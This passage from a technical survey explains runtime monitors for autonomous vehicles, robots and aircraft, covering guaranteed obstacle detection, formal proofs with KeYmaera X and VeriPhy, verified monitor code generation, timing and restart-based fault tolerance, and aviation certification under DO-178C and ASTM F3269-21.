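If the detector finds an obstacle that the neural network missed and the car might hit, the monitor brakes. The guaranteed detection range therefore limits the car's speed. With deceleration a, delay L and available stopping distance D, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The calculation assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds. With the 0.3-second delay used in the wall example, the limit would be about 15.7 m/s.

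The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, excluding objects too close for the main lidar's ground check. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these obstacles and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the detector had found but split in two. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles.

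If these were 7,565 independent trials, the true miss rate would probably be below 0.04%. However, many of the labels mark the same object in successive scans, so the evidence is weaker than that. The excluded objects also matter, because the nearest ground point was 6.7 metres from the main lidar and a car would need other sensors to protect a pedestrian standing just in front of it.

The team also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a vehicle in its path at various speeds and distances. When the neural network failed to report the vehicle and the car was below the speed limit, the results were the same as when the car braked from the start. This comparison is more informative than the number of collisions because some runs began too close for any car to stop. Above the limit, relying on the monitor led to more collisions than braking immediately, as the theory predicts.

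The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also requires the laser beams to return, which very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces may prevent. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. Dense fog would leave the simulated lidar with a range of one metre, too short to reach the nearest ground point the detector needs. The analysis also leaves out later processing steps, including the noise filter, which might discard an obstacle the detector had correctly marked.

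### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

The simple detector does not locate lane boundaries, so the monitor may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. A neural network could supply the boundaries, but safety standards do not allow the monitor to use unverified outputs like these. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose conditions under which the monitor may use such unverified outputs.

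Their rule depends on how information flows through the driving software. For example, a monitor that guards against missed obstacles may use lane detection if neither lane detection nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other's output. It may not use a function that feeds the detector, because one fault could then corrupt the inputs to both the detector and the monitor. It also may not use a function that depends on the detector, because this would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

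The researchers prove that the monitor still protects against a missed obstacle as long as lane detection is correct. They consider this assumption reasonable because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger. In the design they tested, the monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further away.

In simulation, the primary function was made to replay commands recorded on an empty road, as if it had failed to see a parked obstacle. Each result below comes from ten runs.

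| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Lane information therefore removed most of the unnecessary stops. But ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The proof assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane information, and the simulations included no other traffic.

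The design also lets the monitor report a missed obstacle to the primary function, which can then plan a new route before the monitor has to brake. The network in these tests couldn't accept such information, so the researchers tested this feature separately with another planner, which completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

Under these conditions, two functions count as independent if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same camera. This is an important gap because glare could hide an obstacle and the lane markings at the same time. In the tests, one network produced both outputs, which makes a shared failure more plausible.

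Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when both functions fail. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault alone makes the car act unsafely, f₂ the chance that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. The chance of an unsafe action is then f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. The size of the difference depends on these values, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as marginal. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, Synergistic Simplex raises the chance from 20% to 56%. Designers should measure how often the two functions fail together before relying on Synergistic Simplex.

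### What a coverage guarantee leaves out

Some monitors have to estimate distances or speeds with a neural network because no simple detector is available. Statistical methods can limit how often such estimates are wrong, but this is not the same as limiting how often the monitor misses danger.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate safety margins from images, then measure how much it overestimates them in separate recordings. Through a method called conformal prediction, they use these errors to calculate an allowance, which the monitor subtracts from every later estimate. If the result is still positive, the monitor certifies the situation as safe. In new recordings of the same kind, the true margin at a randomly chosen moment has a 90% probability of being at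 least as large as the reduced estimate.

The monitors were tested on real driving data from Waymo, but the images were small overhead views drawn from it, not camera pictures. For one safety condition, one monitor's results per 1,000 time steps work out as follows.

| | Certified safe | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually safe | 837 | 123 | 960 |
| Actually unsafe | 13 | 27 | 40 |

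The monitor met its 90% guarantee but certified about 32% of the unsafe steps as safe. The guarantee allows errors on 10% of steps, and only 4% of steps were unsafe, so a monitor could certify every unsafe step as safe and still meet the guarantee.

A stronger version of the guarantee covers all moments of a recording at once. With it, the monitor certified no unsafe step as safe in the tests, but it certified only 52% of all steps for the same condition. For a harder condition, it certified 4.3%, so a car that needed certification to continue could rarely do so. The monitors also check only whether a condition held over the last few steps, so they don't establish whether the car can still stop.

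Engineers could limit missed danger directly by calculating the allowance from dangerous situations alone. The usual method would need at least nine independent examples for a 90% guarantee and 999 for a 99.9% guarantee. The examples must also resemble the situations the vehicle will meet, so a new city or unusual weather could invalidate the guarantee.

### Checking whether a learned certificate still holds

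Statistical checks can also test the model behind a safety guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with random disturbances. Its barrier certificate is a function B that measures risk, so a higher value is worse, unlike the safety margin h in the previous section. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not increase on average as the system runs. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B, so a system that starts at 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of leaving.

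A neural network that learned the certificate B from data may have got it wrong, or the system may have changed since. The monitor tests whether B is increasing on average, using a calculation that resembles a series of bets. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With the simplest betting rule, the score is the current value of B divided by its starting value, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.4 brings the score to 20. The researchers' own rule adjusts the bets to recent changes in B.

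This guarantee limits false alarms about the certificate, but it sets no minimum on the share of dangerous runs that the monitor detects. A valid certificate that starts at 0.3 allows up to 30% of runs to leave the safe set, and exits within that limit would not be grounds for an alarm.

An alarm doesn't necessarily mean danger, either. In one simulated system, the researchers added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, yet none left the safe set. In another system with an invalid certificate, 43% of runs left the safe set without intervention. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so more than half of the runs that would have left the safe set still did.

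Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a learned policy that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. They introduced faults such as rotated movement commands, and stopped the arm when the monitor raised an alarm. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. They loosened the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run to get earlier alarms, although no fault-free run triggered an alarm. With the 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some runs it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm. Such a system therefore also needs a monitor that checks directly whether the arm can still stop before leaving its workspace.

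## Proving that the monitor does what it should

A monitor with correct inputs can still fail. Its rule may not keep the vehicle safe, its program may not follow the rule, or its computer may not run the program in time. Engineers need separate evidence on each point, because a proof of one doesn't cover the others.

### What makes a rule verifiable

Some rules are far easier to prove than others. These features help:

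| Feature | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Few variables | Engineers can cover every combination of inputs by proof, or sometimes by testing |
| A closed formula, or a loop with a fixed maximum number of passes | The check always finishes, and engineers can calculate the longest time it takes |
| Fixed memory | The program cannot run out of memory during operation |
| Deterministic output | The same inputs always give the same answer, so engineers can reproduce a failure |
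| No learning in operation | The program on the vehicle remains the one that engineers verified |
| A specification separate from the code | Engineers can compare the code with it, and domain experts can review it without reading the code |

Extra variables slow down exhaustive testing, just as they slow down the calculation of safe sets. A computer testing a million combinations a second would take 72 minutes to test every combination of two 16-bit inputs, but almost nine years for three.

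The stopping-distance inequality has all these features if engineers write it down separately from the program. A neural network that is no longer being trained can have several of them too, because it performs a fixed number of calculations in a fixed amount of memory. But a camera image contains thousands of variables, and nobody can write a complete specification of which images show a pedestrian.

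### From a sentence to a proof

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) takes a simple braking rule from a mathematical model to a program running on a small wheeled robot. The rule can be written as a structured sentence, which states the trigger, the condition and the response in a fixed order: "Each time the controller runs, if the obstacle is closer than the distance the robot could cover at top speed before the next run, the robot shall stop."

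Let d be the distance to the obstacle, V the top speed and ε the longest time between runs. The robot may drive only if

d ≥ εV.

With V at 25 cm/s and ε at 0.22 seconds, the threshold is 5.5 centimetres. The rule has no braking term because the robot stops within about 2.5 centimetres, and the researchers allowed for that in the measured distance.

To prove that this rule prevents collisions, engineers need a model of how the robot moves. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a logic for such proofs, called differential dynamic logic, and a program that checks them, KeYmaera X. The logic combines the steps of a computer program with differential equations for motion. A safety claim has the form

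A → [α*] P,

which means that if A is true at the start, P is true after any number of repetitions of α, whatever choices α makes. For the robot, A requires d, V and ε not to be negative. One pass through α consists of a control decision followed by up to ε seconds of motion, and P is the safety constraint d ≥ 0.

In the model, the controller may pick any speed v from zero to V when the test succeeds, and it may stop at any time. The proof therefore covers every controller that obeys the test, however it makes its decisions.

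The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that remains true throughout. If t is the time since the last decision, the invariant is d ≥ v(ε − t), so the robot always has room to continue at its current speed until the next decision.

1. When the robot decides to drive, t is zero and the invariant becomes d ≥ vε. This is true because d ≥ εV and v is at most V.
2. As the robot moves, both sides of the inequality shrink at the rate v, so the inequality remains true.
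3. The next decision comes by the time t reaches ε. Until then the right side is never negative, so d ≥ 0.
4. If the test fails, the robot stops. With v at zero, the invariant requires only d ≥ 0, which was already true.

For models like this one, KeYmaera X can usually complete the proof automatically once a person has supplied the invariant.

Attempting a proof also exposes missing assumptions. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball that starts at height H. The starting height alone is not enough for KeYmaera X to prove that the ball never rises above H, because someone might have thrown the ball upwards. The model must also state, among other things, that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls it down.

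Researchers have used KeYmaera X to verify ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies it to the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for cars. The paper first proves that a general model, which allows many possible controllers, is safe. It then derives specific controllers to which the proof also applies.

These proofs cover only the model. In the robot's model, the obstacle stands still, the robot stops at once and the controller always runs on time. Any of these assumptions may be false for a real robot.

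### Testing whether reality still fits the model

ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives runtime tests from a model after KeYmaera X has proved that every step the model allows is safe. The monitor inserts measured values into these tests to check whether the latest real step is one the model allows. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes this as finishing the proof at run time.

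The controller monitor tests each command before it reaches the motors. A command passes if it sets the robot's speed to zero, or if d is at least εV and the new speed is between zero and V. Otherwise the robot stops, which the proof has shown to be safe.

The plant monitor compares successive sensor readings with the model of the plant, which is the control engineer's term for the machine and its surroundings. It checks that the cycle took no longer than ε and that the new distance still satisfies the invariant. It does not require an exact match with the model, because no sensor is perfect and such a strict check would cause constant alarms.

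Suppose the robot is 20 centimetres from an obstacle and moves at 25 cm/s for 0.2 seconds. The model predicts a new distance of 15 centimetres, but the plant monitor accepts any distance of at least 0.5 centimetres. If the obstacle has moved and is now 2 centimetres away, the plant monitor raises no alarm, but the controller monitor allows only a stop. At 0.3 centimetres, the plant monitor reports a violation.

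After a plant violation, the proof no longer guarantees that any response is safe. The robot can stop as a precaution, but an obstacle could still run into it. Because a plant monitor detects a false assumption only after that assumption has been violated, designers also need evidence that violations are rare.

Both tests also depend on the measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only partial information about their state.

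### From real numbers to machine code

The proof uses numbers with unlimited precision, but a processor has to round. Suppose a program rounds every distance down to a whole centimetre. The 5.5-centimetre threshold becomes 5, and so does a true distance of 5.2. The test 5 ≥ 5 succeeds, so the robot keeps driving at 25 cm/s and hits the obstacle just before the next check.

VeriPhy, the toolchain that Bohrer and colleagues built, prevents this with interval arithmetic. It represents each value by lower and upper bounds guaranteed to contain the true number. The test succeeds only if the lowest possible distance is at least the highest possible threshold, so an uncertain result counts as a failure. In the example, the distance and the threshold would both lie between 5 and 6. Because 5 is less than 6, the test fails and the robot stops.

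The choice of units can avoid rounding. The robot's program measures speed in millimetres per second, time in milliseconds and distance in micrometres, so the threshold is exactly 220 × 250 = 55,000 micrometres. Its 32-bit numbers can represent distances up to about 2.1 kilometres. If a sum exceeds this limit, ordinary arithmetic may produce a negative number, whereas VeriPhy sets the affected bound to infinity.

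VeriPhy then has to turn the rule into machine code without changing its meaning. It exports the proof from KeYmaera X and checks it again with a separate program, which the researchers proved correct in another theorem prover. That check took 6.5 seconds for the robot. VeriPhy next writes the monitor in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with a proof that it preserves a program's behaviour. As long as the monitor reports no violation, the proofs guarantee that the machine code keeps the robot safe, under several conditions:

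- The sensor software reports true values.
- The untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.
- The program does not run out of memory.
- The proof-checking tools are correct, including a solver for arithmetic that the second check does not cover.

The condition on the sensors has the weakest evidence behind it, much weaker than the evidence for the code. The robot's laser sensor was wrong by up to 3 centimetres, more than half the 5.5-centimetre threshold, and it detected only about 94% of obstacles. The researchers added a 3-centimetre allowance for errors in sensing and movement, but no allowance helps if the sensor misses the obstacle.

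In tests on the real robot, a correct controller drove normally and never triggered the controller monitor. A faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, and the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres away and stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres from the obstacle. These demonstrations show that the proved monitor is fast enough and doesn't intervene constantly.

The team has also generated monitors for a train controller and for a more realistic vehicle that controls its acceleration. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work covered robots that follow waypoints and used a new mathematical foundation to make the method more robust and support more kinds of model.

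### Generating a monitor from its specification

Engineers can also write a rule in a specification language and use a tool to generate the program. NASA uses one such language, Copilot, for monitors on experimental drones and rovers. Copilot represents each input as a stream, a sequence with one value per time step. It generates a C program that calls an alarm function when a condition becomes true.

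Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use the example of a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and turns the heat on when the average is below 18 degrees and off when it is above 21. Copilot accepts only rules that need a limited number of past values, so the C program it generates can store the five readings in a fixed-size array and overwrite the oldest each time. The program contains no loops or recursion, so each step always finishes.

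The Copilot compiler could still contain a bug that makes the C program differ from the specification. Proving a whole compiler correct can take a team several years. Scott and colleagues instead built CopilotVerifier, which checks each generated program after compilation, and they finished it in just under a year. It proves three statements:

1. At the start, the values in the C program's memory equal the corresponding values in the specification.
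2. If the two match at any step, they also match after the next step, whatever the inputs.
3. At each step, both call the same alarm functions with the same data.

By induction, the specification and the program behave identically at every step, a relationship called bisimulation. For the thermostat, an automated solver had to prove 5 small claims about the starting values and 44 about a general step. Thirty of the 44 were needed to show that the program never reads or writes outside its array.

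Running the verifier on Copilot's own test examples revealed several faults. Some generated programs accessed memory outside an array, and others were incorrect or would not compile. In one case, the specification defined the sign of zero as 0, but the C program returned 1. Copilot's developers have fixed all the reported faults. Scott and colleagues think random testing would probably have missed some of the memory faults, a few of which had gone unnoticed until recently.

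A successful check still leaves several possible errors:

- **A wrong rule.** If an engineer types 81 degrees instead of 18, the verifier proves that the C program faithfully uses 81.
- **Rounding.** By default, the verifier checks that both versions perform the same floating-point operations in the same order. It doesn't calculate how far rounding moves the result from the true value.
- **Unproved assumptions about inputs.** Adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer has no defined result in C. The user can declare that an input never reaches that value, but the verifier then assumes this without proof.
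- **A later change by the compiler.** The verifier examines the program after translation by Clang, a standard C compiler, with optimisation switched off. Engineers may use stronger optimisation for the version on the vehicle, and must trust Clang not to alter its behaviour.

Scott and colleagues used the verifier on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The verifier proved that the monitors' code matched their specification. The team checked the limits on running time and memory with randomised tests and measurement tools, which give weaker evidence than a proof because the worst case may not occur in a test.

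### R2U2 and RTLola

R2U2 and RTLola also generate monitors from formal specifications. In R2U2, engineers write formulas in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within 40 seconds" to ordinary logic. In RTLola, they write equations that calculate new data streams from incoming ones.

Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give a flight rule for R2U2: after a command to take off, the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds. The formula is

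□((cmd = takeoff) → ♢[0,40](alt ≥ 600)),

where □ means "at every moment" and ♢[0,40] means "at some moment in the next 40 seconds". The monitor can confirm a violation only when the 40 seconds are over, so one that must act earlier needs a predicted value in its formula, such as the altitude at which a recovery would end.

RTLola suits rules that count, average or compare inputs arriving at different times. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues use it to check the positions that other aircraft broadcast, which may be wrong or faked. Every ten seconds, an air taxi must compare the broadcast position with readings from its own active surveillance sensor. The two distances to the other aircraft must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile, and the altitudes to within 200 feet.

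| | R2U2 | RTLola |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Temporal-logic formulas, with probability networks for diagnosing faults | Equations between data streams |
| Checks before use | Designers validate the compiled specification before deployment | Tools calculate a memory limit, and can annotate the generated code so that another program can verify it |
| Form of the monitor | Software, or circuits on a configurable chip | Software, or circuits on a configurable chip |
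| Reported uses | NASA's Swift electric aircraft, the Robonaut2 robot and the Lunar Gateway space station project | Unmanned aircraft |

R2U2's designers first built it for the Swift, an aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan, to check requirements drawn from NASA and Federal Aviation Administration documents. Torens and colleagues report successful tests of RTLola on unmanned aircraft. They also developed a new way to translate its specifications into code that developers can certify under the aviation software standard DO-178C. These uses show that the monitors can run on real vehicles, but they don't show how often the monitors miss a violation.

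Formal languages remove ambiguity, but people can still write the wrong formula. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, used R2U2 in a flight simulator to watch a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft from camera images. One of their rules should raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds. With he as the heading error, the printed formula is

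□((|he| > 10°) U[0,9] (|he| ≤ 8°)),

where U[0,9] means "until, within nine seconds". Under the usual definition of "until", the error must at every moment either be at most 8 degrees or stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8. An error of 9 degrees satisfies neither condition, so it would trigger an alarm immediately, even while the aircraft was correcting its course.

The formula □((|he| > 10°) → ♢[0,9](|he| ≤ 8°)) is closer to the stated intention. It requires every error above 10 degrees to fall to 8 degrees or less within nine seconds. A tool that proves generated code matches its specification would not have caught the original mistake. Engineers can find such mistakes by running the formula on short, made-up recordings whose correct result they already know.

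### Finishing on time

The proof for the robot assumed that its controller runs at least once every 0.22 seconds. That figure came from measurements in which a cycle took between 0.18 and 0.22 seconds, most of it spent communicating with the distance sensor. A slower cycle could still occur, and the plant monitor would detect it only after the cycle had finished, when the robot might already have gone too far.

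A stronger approach is to calculate the worst-case execution time, the longest the program could take on a particular processor. Analysts find the longest path through the program and add up the most time each instruction on it could take. If the longest path has 2,000 instructions and none takes more than 10 nanoseconds, the limit is 20 microseconds. A program with an unbounded loop, which may repeat a calculation any number of times, has no longest path, so analysts can't calculate a limit for it.

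The sum is harder to calculate for modern processors because they keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Fetching data from main memory instead can take a hundred times as long. If analysts can't show which data will be in the cache, they must assume the slower time. The resulting limit is safe but may be many times the usual running time.

The monitor also has to wait for other programs on the same processor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* gives an example with three tasks. The first needs 1 millisecond of processor time in every 3, the second needs 2 in every 8, and the third needs 4 in every 22. Tasks that recur more often have priority, so the third can take up to 12 milliseconds to finish instead of 4, which is still within its deadline of 22.

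The safety margin must also allow for the time between checks. R2U2 typically runs either once or ten times a second, according to He and colleagues. At the lower rate, a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres between checks.

### When the computer underneath fails

A monitor that has been proved correct still cannot protect a vehicle if the operating system crashes or never gives the monitor time to run. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, point out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the primary function. A faulty operating system can remove that protection by stopping the backup controller or the switch.

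One defence is to isolate the monitor from other programs on the same computer. The operating system gives the monitor its own region of memory, which other programs cannot change, and reserves processor time for it. The software that enforces these limits then becomes part of the trusted code. VeriPhy assumes memory isolation without proving it, although other researchers have verified isolation in small operating systems.

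Another defence is to run the monitor on separate hardware. R2U2 and RTLola can run as circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers configure for a particular task, so a crash or an endless loop in the main computer doesn't take processing time from the monitor. A shared power supply or sensor can still cause a common-cause failure. The chip also needs its own way to command the actuators, because if its commands pass through the main computer, a crash there also blocks the backup manoeuvre.

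Abdi and colleagues propose a design for a single processor, which restarts the whole computer fast enough that the vehicle's motion stays safe. In each cycle:

1. The backup controller runs first and places a safe command in the actuators' buffer.
2. The primary function calculates its own command.
3. The decision module runs last and replaces the safe command only if the primary function's command passes its check.
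4. A monitoring task confirms that the backup controller has finished on time, then resets a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer when it runs out.

If the operating system crashes, nothing resets the watchdog, so it restarts the computer without relying on any working software. The computer reloads all its programs from memory that cannot be altered during operation. It then uses saved completion times to find and rerun any backup task that the crash interrupted.

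The restart must leave enough time for this work. In the three-task example, suppose the computer restarts just before the tenth millisecond, when the third task has completed 3 of its 4 milliseconds. The task loses that progress and must start again. Because the other tasks also need computing time, it misses its deadline at 22 milliseconds, even if the restart itself takes no time. A schedule that works in normal operation may therefore be too full for a system that relies on restarts.

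The vehicle also keeps moving during a restart. If a restart takes half a second and the car in the wall example keeps accelerating throughout, the total delay rises from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, and the minimum distance to the wall rises from 42.5 to about 58.8 metres.

The design also assumes a minimum time between crashes. If all three tasks are safety-critical, restarts must be more than 264 milliseconds apart, which is the time the tasks take to return to their starting pattern. A bug that crashes the computer at every start would break this assumption, and reloading the same software would not remove the bug.

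Abdi and colleagues assume that a fault may stop the backup controller but never changes its output. Suppose a faulty program overwrites the distance to an obstacle in the backup controller's memory, changing it from 40 metres to 60. The controller still finishes on time, so the monitoring task resets the watchdog and the computer doesn't restart. A restart-based design therefore also needs memory isolation.

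## Getting a monitor accepted by regulators

Aviation authorities approve aircraft and equipment, so a maker must show that the whole aircraft is safe with the monitor installed. Showing that the code is correct is only part of this. The maker has to support four claims.

| Claim | Typical evidence | A gap that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the hazard | Hazard analysis, proof of the safe set, simulated encounters | A dangerous command that violates no monitored constraint |
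| Its developers worked with the rigour the hazard demands | Records of requirements, reviews and tests | Code that nobody can trace to a requirement |
| It is independent of what it guards | Analysis of common causes | A sensor, map or power supply that both use |
| It adds no new hazard | Analysis of false activations and failed recoveries | A needless pull-up into another aircraft |

Brat and Pai add that a monitor's assurance must be at least as high as that of the system it watches. They also want the monitor to record data for analysis after the flight.

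### Setting the level of rigour

Engineers set the required rigour through a safety assessment of the aircraft. Two SAE guidelines describe the process: ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety analyses. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. For large passenger aircraft, the classes correspond to these limits and design assurance levels:

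| Worst effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| None | No limit | E |

The limits are looser for light aircraft. For the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E allows a rate of 10⁻⁶ and level C even for catastrophic failures.

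The rates apply to random failures, such as a broken wire, whose frequency engineers can estimate from experience. A design mistake, by contrast, is in every copy of the software from the first day. Higher levels require more careful development to reduce such mistakes, but they don't measure how many remain. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, warns that developing software to a particular level does not give it a failure rate. Engineers therefore can't use "10⁻⁹ per hour" as the failure rate of Level A software in a calculation.

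Engineers must classify both missed hazards and false activations. If a ground-collision monitor fails to act, the aircraft hits the ground only if the pilot or autopilot has also made a mistake, but a monitor that pulls up unnecessarily could cause a mid-air collision by itself. When the worst credible result of a false activation is catastrophic, the monitor must be developed to level A, no matter how reliable the primary function is.

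### What the level demands of the code

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. The objectives require developers to trace code to requirements, review it and test it against them. Higher levels also require more independent checking and a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

Suppose the switch starts with the primary function's command and replaces it with the backup's if the margin is too small, an input is invalid or the check is late. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations. The required coverage is as follows.

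| Level | What the tests must exercise | Fewest tests here |
|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement | 1: the margin is too small |
| B | Both outcomes of every decision as well | 2: the margin is too small, then no problem |
| A | Each condition changing the outcome by itself as well | 4: no problem, then each problem alone |

If a programmer had reversed the check for invalid inputs, the single level C test would still select the backup, because the small margin alone is enough. The level A tests would expose the mistake. Requirements-based tests should find it at any level, but only the level A measure would reveal that the relevant test was missing.

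Test coverage and traceability to requirements don't work as measures for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Developers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement. A small conventional monitor avoids both problems, which is much of its appeal to an applicant.

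DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They must justify the assumptions behind each proof and still test the program on its actual computer. If they rely on a tool's output without checking it another way, they may also have to qualify the tool. The proof tools described in the previous section could therefore reduce testing, but the applicant would need to agree in advance with the authority on which objectives each proof satisfies.

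### When a monitor can lower the primary function's level

The SAE guidelines allow a lower assurance level for one part of a system if the dangerous outcome requires two independent parts to go wrong together.

| Worst effect | One part can cause it alone | Two independent parts must both go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A and the other at C or above, or both at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B and the other at D or above, or both at C |

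Each part must still meet the level required for anything it can cause by itself. In the ground-collision example, a needless pull-up could be catastrophic, so the monitor must stay at level A, and the two parts cannot both be developed to B. The autopilot could drop to C if the monitor catches every catastrophic command. But if the autopilot could shake the controls violently enough to break the wing between two checks, a flight-path monitor could not prevent it, and the autopilot would need level A too.

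An autopilot and its monitor need independent requirements as well as independent code. If two teams write them separately, but both work from a specification that gives a mountain's height in feet and labels it as metres, the two programs may make the same error even if they share no code. The guidelines therefore distinguish between functions with independent requirements and items with independent development, and engineers need to examine both.

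Even level C requires detailed records, and a company that buys an autopilot without its source code could hardly show that tests exercised every statement. For catastrophic hazards, the ordinary rules reduce the work on the primary function but don't remove it.

### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

The aviation standard for runtime assurance (ASTM, 2021) allows the primary function to be "unassured", but requires the trusted components to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the primary function would have needed level A, everything that bounds it needs level A.

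F3269-21 has 32 numbered requirements.

| Component | Number | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 9 | Define the safe bounds and the threshold for acting; measure delays from sensor input to completed recovery; prevent harmful jolts at a switchover; detect and handle failures of the trusted parts |
| Input manager | 6 | Screen untrusted data, check all data for consistency, and report the accuracy and delay of its outputs |
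| Safety monitor | 9 | Watch continuously, detect that the system will leave its safe state, select one source of commands, and rank the backups if there are several |
| Switch | 3 | Obey only the monitor and pass on exactly one source |
| Recovery function | 5 | Use only assured data, be ready when selected, and keep the system within bounds |

Designers must define two boundaries. Crossing the outer one means runtime assurance has failed, while crossing the inner one triggers the backup. For the car in the earlier example, the outer boundary is the wall and the inner one is the minimum distance of 42.5 metres.

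The published edition also settles the drafters' debate about untrusted commands. If the monitor inspects the primary function's output directly, that output must first pass through the input manager.

Designers must then calculate where the protection works and confine the system to that region. They combine all the states in which some backup is known to work, D_RF, and all those in which some monitor is known to detect misbehaviour, D_M. The protected region is the overlap:

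D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

Suppose a drone has one backup that works up to 15 m/s and another that works from 12 to 30 m/s, and its monitor works up to 25 m/s. The drone is protected only from 0 to 25 m/s, so the designer must prevent faster flight or improve the monitor.

Read literally, this formula doesn't require the monitor and the backup to address the same hazard. If the only monitor at 20 m/s detects a low battery and the only backup is a climb away from terrain, both sets may include that speed, yet the drone has no protection against either hazard. Nagarajan and colleagues ask for a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* backup at every operating point. Calculating the region separately for each hazard would achieve this.

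ASTM also only recommends, using the word "should", that the recovery function signal the monitor when it cannot provide an output. Without that signal, the monitor might select a backup that has stopped working, so designers would do well to treat it as mandatory.

F3269-21 appears to be the current edition. ASTM (2026) still listed it in the May 2026 contents of its standards volume. A newer document, ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026), complements F3269-21 with vocabulary and analyses for early discussions with a regulator.

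### An illustrative risk budget

A risk budget divides the acceptable accident rate among the ways an accident could happen. Suppose the primary function produces a hazardous output once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the monitor fails to stop one in 10,000 of them. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the rate of unprotected hazards is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

That is a tenth of the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous failure. But if 1% of the hazardous outputs have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a frozen sensor shared by the monitor and the system it checks, those outputs alone contribute 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is ten times the limit.

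| Outputs with a shared cause | Independent failures, per hour | Shared failures, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
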